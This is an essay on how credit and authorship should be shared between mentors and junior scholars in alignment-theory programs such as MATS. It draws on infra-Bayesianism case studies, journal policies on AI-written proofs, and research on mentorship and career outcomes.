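Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that the papers attribute the arguments to Cogentic, DeepMind's system of cooperating AI agents. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) identifies Carlo Pagano as the only human collaborator and adds that Cogentic also wrote the computer-checked versions of the main theorems. Pagano had already proved Stevenhagen's conjecture with Koymans. Cohen and Lenstra, like Stevenhagen, are credited by having the conjecture named after them.

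A week earlier, Google had posted six papers that Cogentic wrote with no human involvement beyond the initial prompt, according to *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026). One of them improves on a bound for factoring whole numbers that had stood since 1992. In such a case, a person could claim credit only for the prompt. Naming a well-known open problem contributes very little, but a prompt that contains a mentor's unpublished definitions and conjecture contributes the same things Abbott gave Novak.

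Publishers' rules don't allow the model to be listed as an author. According to the American Mathematical Society's *Ethical Guidelines and AMS Journal Policies*, the Society has adopted a statement on AI from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals. COPE holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. It requires authors to disclose how they used such a tool and holds them responsible for the whole paper, including the parts the tool produced. The ICMJE excludes chatbots on the same grounds, and a model would also fail McNutt and colleagues' requirement of personal accountability.

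These rules change the positions of mentor and scholar. Suppose a model proves Abbott's private conjecture overnight, and Novak spends the next two months on it. If Novak simplifies the argument and finds new consequences, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did, Novak has clearly earned a place on the byline. Abbott's claim also becomes stronger, because the conjecture may now be the largest human contribution to the theorem. If Novak only tidies the model's text, the case for Abbott as sole author is weakened by the fact that an author has to answer for the proof, and Novak may be the only one of the two who has checked every step.

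## When do scholars publish without their mentor's name?

According to the American Mathematical Society, an adviser who supplied the problem for a mathematics thesis rarely signs the resulting papers, even after contributing substantially. Several people have likewise developed Kosoy's ideas in alignment theory under their own names alone, though in forum posts rather than papers. MATS's *Winter 2024* lists 19 papers, each with at least one author who isn't marked as a scholar.

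### The custom for thesis papers

The Society's statement on directing PhD theses explains how the custom disadvantages advisers. Advisers could often have solved the problems they give students and published the results themselves. Helping a student become an original researcher takes a lot of work and, unlike in a laboratory science, doesn't necessarily advance the adviser's own research. Advisers therefore have fewer publications, which can count against them in a tenure review.

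For this reason, mathematicians seldom advise PhD students before getting tenure. Untenured mathematicians made up 16% of the tenure-eligible faculty in doctoral departments, but at most 3% of the advisers of people who received PhDs between mid-2003 and mid-2004. A tenured mathematician was therefore at least six times as likely as an untenured one to be one of those advisers.

The custom may have weakened since the statement, which dates from 2005 and was last revised in 2015, according to the American Mathematical Society's (AMS) *Policy Statements and Guidelines*. No one appears to have published a count of how many thesis papers students sign alone. Joint work has become more common overall. Nearly 70% of the articles that the AMS analyzed in 2015 had more than one author, and the number of single-author papers had fallen slightly over a decade. But these figures are weak evidence about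 theses, because a student can still publish a thesis chapter alone in a field where most papers are joint.

The reasoning only partly applies to a program like MATS, where a mentor may depend on grants instead of having tenure. Scholars also have only 10 to 12 weeks, while doctoral students have years to develop their own approach to a problem, so a scholar's result will often still be recognizably the mentor's idea.

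### A scholar expands the mentor's draft

A MATS scholar published *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024) without their mentor's name. The scholar explains in the preface that the idea came from Kosoy and that the post expands one of her drafts into a more accessible description.

The idea concerns how two learning agents might come to cooperate when neither can hold a complete model of the other. In each round of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent has a list of hypotheses about how the other behaves. It picks one of those under which it could earn the most and acts on it until the other player's behavior contradicts it. Then it picks again from the remaining hypotheses.

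Both agents therefore start by defecting, in the hope of getting 3. Both are disappointed and lower their demands. If the demands fall at a similar rate, the agents eventually try hypotheses in which both cooperate most of the time. Some of these hypotheses work like passwords, predicting that if an agent plays an exact sequence of moves, the other will cooperate for as long as it does. When both agents happen to finish their passwords at the same moment, each sees what it expected and has no reason to change again.

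The post includes a proof that if one of the hypotheses on an agent's list is true, a patient enough agent will earn at least what that hypothesis guarantees. The proof requires that the agent can always return to its starting position, so that no mistake is permanent. The claim that two agents will usually end up cooperating, or close to it, is only a conjecture supported by informal arguments. Three or more players may reach an outcome that they would all agree to improve.

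It's hard to tell how much of this the scholar added, because the preface doesn't separate Kosoy's draft from later additions. The proof could be the scholar's, Kosoy's or both. The preface uses "I", but most of the rest uses "we", as is normal in mathematics, so it's unclear whether "we believe" includes Kosoy.

Kosoy later reviewed the post on the forum and disclosed that she was hardly impartial, because the scholar had written it with her guidance and based it on her work. She considers the ideas new, as far as she knows, and possibly important for understanding how agents interact. She also thinks that the argument is informal and doesn't yet include even a rigorous conjecture, although the scholar labels two statements as conjectures. Under the AMS guidelines, someone who supplied this much of the content should be offered authorship. The post doesn't mention whether Kosoy was.

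### A scholar reports that the idea doesn't work yet

*Infra-Bayesian Logic* came out of SERI MATS, as the program was then called. AIXI gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, so an infra-Bayesian version of it would need a way to measure simplicity. Kosoy had outlined a logical language for this in her short notes on the forum. If every hypothesis can be written in that language, the length of its description is a measure of its complexity.

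The scholars filled in details, worked through examples, and looked for a semantics, a rule that gives every expression in the language a mathematical meaning. The natural choice is to let "and" stand for the overlap between two sets of beliefs. They also wanted every operation to be continuous, so that a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output.

Overlaps don't behave like this. A belief that some quantity is exactly 0.5 agrees completely with a belief that it is exactly 0.5 + δ if δ is zero, but contradicts it for any other δ, however small. The scholars tried several alternatives and report finding none that works for the full language. They could not tell whether the obstacle is technical or a sign of something deeper. A more limited version of the language, for finite sets, avoids the problem and is enough for all their examples.

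The scholars credit the idea to Kosoy at the start and thank her for "providing ideas and reading drafts". Readers can compare the paper with her public notes to see most of what the scholars added. The acknowledgment doesn't specify which ideas she provided, and they could include some of the candidates that failed. But the scholars' main contribution is clear enough, and it is useful to anyone who might otherwise have spent a month on the same candidates.

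### A scholar criticizes the agenda

David Matolcsi wrote *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* in February 2023, toward the end of three and a half months as one of Kosoy's scholars in SERI MATS. When MATS advertised her stream in 2024, it referred applicants to the review "for some criticism".

Matolcsi found many definitions and conjectures in infra-Bayesianism, but very few useful properties that anyone had proved for infra-Bayesian agents and not for AIXI. He also doubted that the first dangerous AI systems would resemble an idealized agent closely enough for the theory to help. He thought it handled one kind of puzzle well, in which somebody has predicted the agent's choice in advance. He mainly advised newcomers to try the underlying problems themselves before spending months on Kosoy's framework. He supported her continuing the work and thanked her for answering his questions.

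Kosoy provided the review's subject and a good deal of explanation, but none of its conclusions. She could hardly have been listed as an author, because readers would have wondered which criticisms she had softened.

On the same day, Matolcsi published a technical companion, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, with a more exact credit note. He writes that all the theorems come from the academic literature or from Kosoy's writings. The later examples, which explore the limits of infra-Bayesian learning, are his own.

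Even this leaves a gap. An earlier example concerns ordinary learning, so the note doesn't cover it. It features an agent whose hypotheses all treat each observation as random, with odds that depend only on the agent's latest action. The agent follows an odd rule: take the worse of two actions for as long as the observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, then switch to the better action forever. If the observations are really fair coin flips, the pattern soon breaks, and the expected number of bad rounds is only

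1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

This is an excellent rule by the agent's own standards. But if the observations really do alternate, the agent takes the worse action for the rest of its life. The example shows clearly why good performance on an agent's own hypotheses doesn't guarantee good performance outside them. A reader can't tell from the note who thought of the example.

### Explaining someone else's theory

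Diffractor and Kosoy's original sequence now recommends Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* as the introduction to read instead. Unlike the other three works, Gelb's text doesn't describe itself on its contents page as the product of a training program, so it may not be a scholar's work in the sense used here. It is still a good example of someone building a reputation on other people's theory.

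People had wanted a clearer explanation for years. At least three others had written introductions by April 2023, and in March 2023 somebody offered a $500 prize for an explanation in game-theoretic terms. Gelb's version has five parts. The first post, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, explains why a learning agent can't treat every possible environment as equally likely. The second part covers ordinary reinforcement learning, and the third extends it to sets of probability distributions. Gelb keeps the mathematics simple by leaving the more general objects, which came early in the 2020 sequence, until the last part.

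In the first sentence of the contents page, Gelb traces the framework to Kosoy's agenda. Gelb also mentions an algorithm, several theorems and some known performance bounds there, but doesn't identify which results are new. This matters less in an introduction than in a research paper, because Gelb's contribution is the selection, order and explanation of the material, which readers can compare with the original.

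### Should the mentor sign?

The best reason for mentors to leave their names off a paper is to let readers see the scholar's independence. Readers of Matolcsi's review, for example, won't suspect that Kosoy told him what to think.

Publishing without the mentor's name also lets scholars disagree with the mentor, though it doesn't remove all the pressure to agree. A scholar who needs the mentor's endorsement for an extension may soften criticism without being asked. The link from Kosoy's stream page is therefore worth more than a general promise that criticism is welcome, because it let applicants see that a former scholar had publicly criticized her agenda and that the program was willing to show them the criticism.

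Sometimes the mentor hasn't contributed enough to be an author. A mentor who holds a weekly group call and makes a few comments on a draft may deserve only an acknowledgment, particularly if the scholar chose the topic. For the haggling post, Kosoy supplied both the idea and a draft, so this reason doesn't apply.

She argues for signing that post mostly so that the record shows where the idea came from. The preface is honest, but anyone who finds the idea through a reference list will credit the scholar with it. Appel's 2020 credit note has already dropped out of citations in this way.

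A coauthor also shares responsibility for the proofs. The haggling post includes a long proof in an appendix, and Kosoy's review discusses the idea without vouching for that proof. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* thanks her for reading drafts, which gives some reassurance, but less than coauthorship would. A scholar without a coauthor should probably ask someone to check a proof line by line and name that person in the acknowledgments.

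Mentors can bring attention to a scholar's work without signing it. Kosoy used her scholars' work to recruit in *Agent Foundations track in MATS*, and a January 2026 call for applicants to her mentorship at PIBBSS links to the haggling post. A post can also attract readers without her name. On LessWrong, where readers vote on posts, Matolcsi's review had 109 points, compared with 81 for the announcement of Appel and Kosoy's COLT paper and 30 for the haggling post. These are only three posts, and a critical review of a difficult theory probably interests more people than an addition to it.

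On balance, the scholar should normally be the sole author of criticism, and usually of an explanation of published work. When a scholar turns a mentor's unpublished draft into a post, joint authorship is the better default. If the mentor declines, the scholar could add a sentence to the preface saying what the draft already contained.

### Signing alone is different from working alone

A facilitator of BlueDot's technical AI safety course, writing on LessWrong, advises junior researchers not to attempt their first paper alone. He or she recommends SPAR or another part-time program instead, and gives several reasons:

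- A newcomer can't yet tell which problems are both worth solving and solvable, and a mentor can.
- Someone working alone may get no feedback until the draft is finished, while a team can point out within days that an approach won't work or that the result already exists.
- Few newcomers have all the skills a paper needs, from engineering to academic writing.
- It's easy to give up when nobody is expecting any progress.

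The facilitator estimates that a typical NeurIPS paper takes about four months, with a senior author working 2 to 5 hours a week and three others working 15 to 20 hours a week each. One person would need roughly six months of full-time work to do the same. The facilitator adds that papers with one or two authors were very rare at NeurIPS in 2025.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't account for how many solo papers were submitted. NeurIPS is also a machine learning conference. In mathematics, where a proof doesn't need a team to run experiments, about 30% of articles still have a single author. But the points about choosing a problem and getting feedback apply to theory too, perhaps even more, because a theorist can spend months on a statement that turns out to be false or already known.

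None of this is an argument against a scholar signing alone. The scholars behind the haggling post, the logic post and the critical review all had a mentor to help them choose problems and answer their questions. They had most of the benefits the facilitator describes, but the author line doesn't show it. A newcomer who sees only one name on such a post could easily conclude that people do this kind of work without help.

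### Forum posts and arXiv papers

Most theorists who want a formal record post a paper on arXiv, a free online archive where researchers share work, usually before peer review. A forum post is quicker and suits work that is hard to turn into a conventional paper, such as a research direction, a failed attempt or a critical review.

Forum posts can also be a better record of who did what. Their authors can explain in plain words where an idea came from, as all these scholars did to some extent, and other people can add to the record on the same page. Kosoy's disclosure about the haggling post appears below it, where readers can find it. A comment like that about a paper would normally appear somewhere else.

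Papers are much easier to count and cite than forum posts. MATS's list of papers from the winter 2024 cohort gives each paper's authors and citation count, and includes no forum posts. Of the cohort's 63 scholars, 32 appear on at least one of the papers. The other 31 may have written posts, published later or published nothing, but the list doesn't show which. Anyone who judges the program by its papers will therefore miss a scholar whose main result is a post.

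Theory papers don't always get many citations, though. Cataltepe and Kosoy's string machines paper has 3, while the median for the 19 papers is 20. The same work also exists as a forum post, so Cataltepe has both a formal publication to cite and a plain account of how the project came about. This is probably the best arrangement for a scholar with a finished theorem, as long as each version links to the other.

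In October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap in response to AI. This will hardly affect a scholar with one paper, but it could affect a mentor, because the scholars in a cohort all finish at about the same time. A mentor who personally submitted papers for five scholars would have to wait until the third month to submit the last one. But the limit applies to the person who submits, so each scholar could submit their own paper without delay, even with the mentor as a coauthor.

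The limit may also affect which results become papers. Someone with several small results in the same month can combine them, save some for later, or post them on a forum. Combining them makes it harder to tell who deserves credit if different people proved different parts. Separate posts with one or two names each would then show this more clearly, though fewer people would cite them.

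## What does a result inside someone else's agenda do for a junior's career?

When a scholar proves a theorem about string machines during the program, very few people can judge it properly, and those people rarely do the hiring. Everyone else has to rely on the venue, the citation count, and the mentor's reputation and letter. Alignment programs publish some outcomes for their alumni, but none seems to report theorists separately, so most of the evidence on how such a result affects a career comes from studies of other sciences.

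### Who judges a specialized theorem?

Mentors are in the best position to judge how much a scholar contributed, because they know which definitions existed before the scholar arrived, where the first proof broke down and how much help the scholar needed. But they also have a stake in that judgment, because the theorem advances their own agenda.

As with Abbott and Novak's paper, the theorem gives a funder of alignment research more evidence about the agenda's progress than about whether the scholar could run a project.

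AI companies are probably the hardest to impress with such a result. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that organizations hire very selectively and that AI is raising the standard for what a person has to contribute. A proof about sets of probability distributions shows a company that the scholar is good at mathematics, but it is weaker evidence now that models find proofs too.

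A PhD admissions committee has an easier decision, because it mainly needs evidence that the applicant can do research and doesn't have to believe in the agenda. The student's difficulty is later finding a supervisor in the department who will take on the topic.

Mathematics departments look for depth and a connection to mathematics they already know. Cataltepe and Kosoy's conjecture that certain string machines recognize only regular languages has such a connection, since any theoretical computer scientist knows what a regular language is. The haggling post is much less connected to familiar mathematics, and its main claim is informal. A scholar could put the same effort into either kind of project and have very different evidence to show someone who doesn't know them.

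All of these readers have weak information. MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave the applicants. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. Publication record was the most consistent signal, so a scholar whose only result is a forum post is at some disadvantage.

### Where alignment scholars end up

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. In another announcement, MATS specifies that these figures cover people who graduated before 2025, so they leave out anyone who was still looking for a first job.

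Careers look less settled soon after the program. MATS found that 61% of a 2024 extension cohort of 36 were working full-time on AI safety within five months. A third were doing independent research, usually on grants, and 22% were pursuing a PhD. Only 6% were at technical safety organizations, and 17% had not found employment by that December.

MATS's latest alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. A breakdown by cohort covers 106 of them. Across all cohorts combined, about 64% had published something since the program, a third had a paper at a top conference, and 46% had received funding. The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more likely to answer it.

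Its employment figures are hard to use. The same addition puts 95% of respondents at AI safety organizations and 81% at frontier labs, so at least three-quarters must be counted in both groups. The accompanying text gives a range of 50% to 80% or more for safety organizations.

In the survey, alumni also named what they credit for the program's effect on them. Increased skill came first, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from the mentor (21). According to the analysis, alumni name skill less often than networks and credentials, but this is true only if the last three are added together, for 75 of the 126 answers.

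None of these figures separates theory from empirical work, and separating them might not help much. If 15 respondents were theorists and 12 of them had found work in the field, the observed rate would be 80%, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

PIBBSS's 2024 retrospective describes 12 projects and gives more detail about individuals. Agustin Martinez Suñé, who combined automated planning with language models to get measurable safety guarantees, received a postdoc offer that PIBBSS attributes directly to the fellowship. Yevgeny Liokumovich extended some results in singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning that other people had developed. He was already an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, so he could spend three months on someone else's theory with little risk to his career. PIBBSS says its fellows were more senior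 on average than the year before, and it thinks this led to more complete research. Six of the eight mentors who rated the outcomes gave them at least 7 out of 10.

The retrospective also gives details that the factored space paper leaves out about Magdalena Wache, one of the paper's three equal contributors. She was a fellow that summer. PIBBSS credits her with a "comprehensive formalization" of factored space models and praises her for making complex ideas accessible without losing rigor. An employer who found only the paper would see her name after that of the person whose earlier theory it reframes. PIBBSS doesn't report how the paper affected her career.

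The only public evidence for Kosoy's agenda is one sentence in her advertisement for the winter 2023 stream, where she mentioned that a scholar from her winter 2022 cohort now had a long-term position working on the agenda. She didn't name the scholar or say how many others had wanted such a position. No public source shows whether the same person wrote the cohort's most impressive work, which was still unpublished. Her example does show that a few months of work on someone else's agenda can lead to a job there.

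### Can one paper with an established mentor matter?

One study suggests that writing a paper with a top scientist early on can help a junior's career. *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers* (Li, Aste and colleagues, 2019) followed 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics whose careers lasted at least 20 years. It examined whether each had, within three years of their first publication, written a paper with someone in the top 5% of their discipline by citations.

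The difference was largest for people with no other advantage. Among juniors outside the top tenth in early papers, early citations and institutional prestige, 27.2% of those with a top coauthor were top scientists themselves 20 years into their careers, compared with 15.7% of those without one.

Li and colleagues also compared pairs of juniors with similar early records, only one of whom had a top coauthor. Over 20 years, the junior with the top coauthor collected 18% to 37% more citations on average, depending on the field. The gap remained after the researchers excluded citations to the early papers, so the famous name on the first paper can't explain all of it. Part of the reason seems to be that juniors who had worked with one top scientist went on to work with more.

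They admit they can't rule out another explanation, that top scientists pick the best students. Their own regressions are a reason to take it seriously. When they held early record and institution constant, having a top coauthor raised the odds of becoming a top scientist by only 14% to 19%. For the group that started at 15.7%, that would raise the chance to about 18%, well short of 27.2%.

This study fits a short placement best, because one paper is enough to count. But it covers neither mathematics nor computer science, and it defines a top scientist by citations. A theorist with a small agenda may be well outside the top 5%, however good the work is, and a mentor's name won't impress readers who don't recognize it.

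Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to separate the effect of good mentoring from that of a good reputation. Their sample of 37,157 mentors and students includes mathematicians. They put mentors into groups of six who were similar on 11 measures, such as citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. The winners' students who graduated before the prize couldn't have benefited from its prestige, yet they were 2.1 times as likely to win prizes themselves as students of the matched mentors.

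For about ten years after graduating, though, these students averaged 28 citations a year, compared with 37 for the others. They overtook the others only later. If alignment theory works similarly, counting papers a year after the program won't show which mentors taught their scholars the most.

### How close should a junior stay to the mentor?

Ma and colleagues also found that students did better if they studied different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small part of their work with them. Someone who wrote every paper with the mentor had log odds of winning a prize 1.5 lower than someone who wrote none. If a share x of a person's papers are with the mentor, this multiplies the odds by

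e^(−1.5x).

If a scholar writes every paper with a mentor (x = 1), the odds are less than a quarter of what they would otherwise be. If one paper in 20 is with a MATS mentor (x = 0.05), the odds fall by only 7%. Taken at face value, the result is a reason not to spend a career as someone's coauthor, but it is little reason to avoid one joint paper.

In computer science, Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022), in *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, reach a blunter conclusion, that the sooner graduates stop, the better. They sorted graduates by how much of each year's output they wrote with their former adviser:

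| After the PhD | Mean h-index after 10 years | Mean citations after 10 years | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped almost at once | 38 | 4,520 | 599 |
| Stopped over about five years | 36 | 3,682 | 364 |
| Kept collaborating | 32 | 2,541 | 30 |

(A person with an h-index of 38 has 38 papers with at least 38 citations each.) The last group is tiny. Its members had somewhat more successful advisers than the rest, so bad advisers don't explain the result.

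There are two reasons to doubt that stopping helped. First, those who stopped at once were already more independent as students, writing 49% of their papers with the adviser, compared with 69% for those who never stopped. Second, the share of papers written with an adviser depends on the total. Suppose two people each write five papers with their adviser, then one writes 95 more without the adviser and the other writes only five more. Their shares are 5% and 50%, and the first will look both more independent and more successful just from having written more. The same objection applies in part to Ma and colleagues, although they control for the student's citations.

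Working on a mentor's topic is a separate question from coauthoring with them. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined both for more than 500,000 mentor–student pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. It measured how far apart the mentor's and student's papers were in a citation network. Students who ended up a moderate distance from their mentor had the most impact, and those who stayed very close or went very far had less.

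Students who surpassed their mentors typically started on topics where the mentor had published a little, then moved into new ones. Very few surpassed the mentor on the mentor's main topics. Writing with the mentor's other collaborators was associated with higher impact in all three fields. Continuing to write with the mentor after the first five years was associated with lower impact in two of them, and in physics, heavy collaboration with the mentor was associated with lower impact even within those five years.

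For a theory scholar, the equivalent of a secondary topic would be a side problem the mentor has posed but not pursued. I would not rely heavily on this comparison, because it is based on people with at least 20 papers, and a whole alignment agenda might count as one topic in such a network.

Good evidence also supports the opposite advice. In *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance*, Ding, Liu and colleagues studied 11,289 new biomedical faculty members over their first ten years of independence. Those whose research overlapped more with their adviser's won more federal grants, published more and received more citations. Ding and colleagues attribute this mainly to tacit knowledge, meaning skills learned by working alongside an expert, and less to the adviser's status.

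These findings can both be true. Ding and colleagues cover the first decade of people who already had faculty jobs, while Xing and colleagues follow careers of 30 years or more, so closeness to a mentor may help early and hurt later. Overlap in topic is also different from coauthorship, since a scholar can work on the mentor's agenda but publish alone.

Tacit knowledge surely matters in theory as well. It is hard to learn from a paper which assumptions are worth removing. In the summer 2023 program, 61% of scholars told MATS that at least half of the program's value had come from their mentor. A scholar also gets a hard problem that somebody has already made precise, which could otherwise take a newcomer years to find. It is less clear how much of this a person can absorb in 10 to 12 weeks, when the median PhD in Rosenfeld and Maksimov's data took four years.

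A program mentor may be most useful as a second mentor. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) analyzed more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry, and found that PhD students with several supervisors did better than those with one. Success was measured by how many PhD students a person later supervised, which means little outside universities. Having supervisors from different specialties made both great success and complete failure more likely. In biomedicine, *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more than graduate ones. A scholar who arrives with a PhD and their own specialty is therefore in a rather different position from one who knows only the agenda.

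### How do readers divide the credit for a joint paper?

Rosenfeld began his study after his department chair reprimanded him for publishing a few more papers with his doctoral adviser, most of them left over from his PhD. The chair thought they could harm his career. Some evaluators evidently discount joint work. The best evidence on whom this hurts comes from economics, where authors usually list themselves alphabetically.

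Listing authors alphabetically can affect their careers. Einav and Yariv (2006), in *What's in a Surname?*, found that faculty with surnames early in the alphabet were significantly more likely to have tenure at the top ten American economics departments, even after accounting for ethnicity, religion and country of origin. They found no such pattern in psychology, where authors don't normally use alphabetical order, so that custom is the most likely cause. The effect presumably builds up over many papers, so it should matter less for a scholar with one theorem than for someone who spends a career in theory.

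Readers also fill in missing information with what they already believe about the authors. Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work*, collected the CVs of 613 economists who came up for tenure at leading American universities. An additional coauthored paper was associated with a 7.4% increase in the probability of tenure for men and 4.7% for women. Women who wrote mostly alone had tenure rates similar to men's. The gap was smaller when women wrote with other women.

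CVs can't show whether the women had contributed less, so Sarsons and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, participants saw quiz scores for two people, either separately or as a combined total, and predicted how each would do on later quizzes. When they saw only the total and the quizzes were on a stereotypically male subject, they expected less of the woman. In the second, the researchers used human resources staff and traced most of the difference in credit to the staff's beliefs about how well men and women perform.

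Inside Higher Ed reports that Sarsons found no such effect in a small sample of sociologists, who put the lead author first. Listing authors by contribution may therefore protect people readers would otherwise underrate.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment with mentors and scholars, but the logic carries over. Suppose a reader expects work worth m from the mentor and s from the scholar, and then sees a joint paper worth T. A reader who updates consistently will credit the scholar with

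s + k × (T − m − s),

where k is the fraction of the reader's uncertainty (measured as variance) that concerns the scholar. With m = 5, s = 2 and T = 9, the paper is 2 points better than expected. If the reader is equally unsure about both people, k is ½ and the scholar gets 3. If the reader knows exactly what the mentor contributed, k is 1 and the scholar gets 4.

A mentor's detailed public record can thus help a scholar's reputation, because readers can see what the mentor had already contributed and credit the scholar with the rest. If the mentor's conjecture was private, readers can't tell how much the mentor contributed, so they attribute more of any surprise to the mentor. In either case, s starts too low, and it starts even lower for a scholar from a group that readers underrate.

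### The mentor's letter

A mentor's recommendation letter can describe what the junior contributed, which the byline doesn't show. If the mentor writes that the junior found the missing condition after the mentor had spent a month on it, a mathematics department learns more about the junior than it could from the theorem. References also matter within alignment. In the MATS selection data, those from people at AI safety organizations were more strongly associated with selection than any other kind.

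General praise from mentors is common. After MATS's summer 2023 program, mentors rated their enthusiasm for a scholar's continued research at 7 out of 10 or higher for 94% of scholars. MATS also found that when mentors score several qualities separately, a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation. Based on interviews about hiring, MATS recommended standardized mentor evaluations. These would make mentors' judgments easier to compare, but if the scores mostly repeat one impression, an employer will still learn more from a concrete account of who did what.

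Mentors may also prefer scholars who resemble them. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which 62 highly productive mentors named their most successful protégés and overwhelmingly chose people whose careers were nearly identical to their own. A scholar who leaves the agenda after one good theorem might get a less enthusiastic recommendation than one who stays, even though the evidence above mostly favors moving some distance away.

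Coauthorship can later disqualify the person best placed to write a junior's reference letter. Universities often require "arm's length" letters for tenure and promotion, and the American Mathematical Society explained in a 2015 note that this frequently rules out doctoral advisers, postdoctoral advisers and coauthors. In a small field, the rule may exclude most of the senior people who understand the work. The Society objects that senior mathematicians who took part in medium-to-large collaborations can still assess their junior colleagues fairly.

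Alignment theory is a very small field. The SPAR paper on infra-Bayesian agents has fifteen authors, and a strict arm's-length rule would bar all of them from writing letters for each other. A scholar who publishes without the mentor might still be able to get an arm's-length letter from them, because a program mentor is neither a doctoral nor a postdoctoral adviser and so isn't excluded on a literal reading of the rule. A university that asked about the relationship might well disagree. The rule matters only to people who become professors, usually years after the program, and it doesn't stop a mentor from writing for a first job or a PhD application.

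### Few jobs and slow publication

Jobs within the agenda itself are the hardest to find. Kosoy's group had two members when she failed to raise money for a third, and her 2025 mentorship program also went unfunded. She had earlier planned internships in Israel for people interested in the agenda, but postponed them indefinitely because of the war. A scholar who gets a position in such a group may depend on one person for a salary, research problems, feedback and references, and could lose them all at once if that person runs out of money or changes direction.

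The theorem also has to help the junior get other jobs, and it can only do that if people can read it. Proofs take time to write and check, and scholars often have to apply for their next position before they finish. In the 2025 alumni survey, 36% of respondents from the most recent cohort had published since the program, compared with 77% from earlier cohorts. After summer 2023, 75% of scholars still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment.

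A mentor can delay publication by taking months to read a draft, or by asking for a more general theorem that would suit the agenda better. The mentor loses little, since one more paper will hardly change an established reputation, but the scholar may have nothing else to show. Kosoy didn't explain why her scholar's most impressive work was unpublished. Perhaps the scholar chose not to publish it, or a proof was unfinished. Whatever the reason, anyone considering hiring the scholar at the time would have had to take Kosoy's word for the quality of the work.

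## What should mentor and scholar agree on, and what happens if they disagree?

A mentor and a scholar can settle most questions about credit in an hour during the first week, when neither knows which part of the work will matter. These questions are much harder to settle once there is a theorem. By then the scholar may have nothing else to show employers, and may need the mentor's endorsement for an extension or a recommendation letter for a job.

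### Five decisions for the first week

The order of names is the easiest decision. The mentor and scholar can list their names alphabetically or by contribution, and should plan to say which on the paper's first page, because readers can't tell from two names alone.

The mentor and scholar also need a test for authorship. The UK Research Integrity Office (UKRIO), a charity that advises researchers, suggests asking whether the work would have been meaningfully different without the person (*Good Authorship Practice*, 2025). Someone who supplies a missing lemma clearly passes, but so does nearly every mentor, because without the mentor the scholar would probably have worked on something else. A narrower test would be whether the person supplied a definition, statement or proof idea that the paper uses.

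The *Authorship Guidelines* of Levenstein Lab, a theory group, are more generous. Lab members should offer authorship to anyone whose discussions significantly shaped a project's concepts, and should make the offer when in doubt, because another name does the existing authors almost no harm. That is reasonable for a sixth author, but adding a second author harms the scholar more because the paper no longer shows that they can work alone.

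The third decision is who may publish, and by when. MIT tells its researchers not to post a manuscript publicly without their supervisor's approval, with limited exceptions. If a program mentor has the same power, a slow reply can hold up the scholar's only result. UKRIO's *Template Authorship Strategy Agreement* (2025) suggests setting a time limit for coauthors who don't respond, and gives 6 or 12 months as examples. Either is too long for a scholar who needs a job after a 12-week program.

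Even with a shorter deadline, the mentor has to agree in advance to what happens if they don't reply. UKRIO treats naming an author without permission as a serious breach of research integrity, and removing one who has earned a place as a breach too. Without an advance agreement, a scholar whose mentor doesn't reply can neither add the mentor's name nor leave it off.

The pair should also agree on what the scholar may say about the mentor's unpublished ideas. A scholar can hardly describe the project in a job application without mentioning the conjecture. But the mentor may have mentioned several other ideas over ten weeks of calls that the project never used, and may reasonably want to keep those private for a while.

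Finally, someone will probably want to continue working on the problem after the program. A scholar who has spent weeks learning the subject loses a lot if the mentor gives the next step to somebody else without warning, and the mentor can't let a departed scholar block part of the research agenda. The simplest rule is that both may continue, but each must tell the other first.

### When to reopen the agreement

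A plan made in the first week won't last, because theory projects change too much. Five events in particular should prompt the pair to revisit it.

| Event | What may change | A reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| The conjecture fails | The scholar may now be supplying the statement as well as the proof | Record who found the counterexample and who proposed the repair |
| A new collaborator supplies the missing lemma | The paper has a third contributor | Offer authorship before using the lemma |
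| An AI system finds the proof | The scholar's main task disappears | Record who posed the problem, who checked the proof and who extended it |
| The scholar leaves | Somebody else may finish the work | List what the scholar has done so far and agree on how the paper will credit it |
| Someone else publishes first | The statement is no longer new | Post the existing work quickly with its dates, then decide what is still worth publishing |

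When a scholar leaves, the mentor and scholar can't safely rely on customs from laboratory science. Partin and Hosseini (2025), in *Using the contributor role taxonomy (CRediT) as a tool*, describe how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) handles disputes among its own researchers. They say a departed colleague may have conceived a project and designed its experiments, but the work of those who later collect the data and write the paper will probably count for more. In a theory paper, the departed scholar's lemma may still be the hardest step, however much text others add.

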